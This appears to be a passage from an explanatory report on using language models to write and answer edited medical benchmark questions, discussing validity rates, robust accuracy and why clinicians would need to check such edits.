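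The validity figure also reflects both how well a model edits questions and how well it answers them, because the model that wrote each edit also had to answer the edited question. A good edit counted as a failure if the model answered incorrectly, while a useless edit could count as valid if the model wrongly gave the intended answer and the judge found the change plausible. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma, judged plausibility, and no clinician checked their judgements.

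To score well on robust accuracy, a model only has to answer questions. If a question gives the patient's weight as 100 kilograms, the model can find the dose with one multiplication. To write the edited question, it has to work backwards from the dose to the weight and keep the rest of the case consistent. The DeepSeek model's 10.0% is therefore not an estimate of how many edited questions it would answer correctly. To measure that, a tester would have to give every model the same set of question pairs with independently checked answers.

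This result is a reason for caution about using language models to produce such pairs. At the rates in this study, 100 attempts would yield about 25 valid edits and 43 whose answer had not changed. If a benchmark kept all 100 with the intended answers as its reference, and the correct answer to those 43 was really unchanged, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on all 43. Its robust accuracy could be at most 57%.

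If a tester keeps only the edits that the model itself then answers as intended, the model that wrote them is guaranteed full marks on the edited questions, and any faulty edit that it misreads in the intended direction stays in the set. Someone else has to check the edits by answering each edited question without knowing what the edit was supposed to do, as Li and colleagues' annotators did for CORE-100. In medicine the annotators would have to be clinicians. To get 100 edits worth showing them, a tester would need about 400 attempts at the average rate, or 160 from MedGemma, even before the clinicians rejected any.
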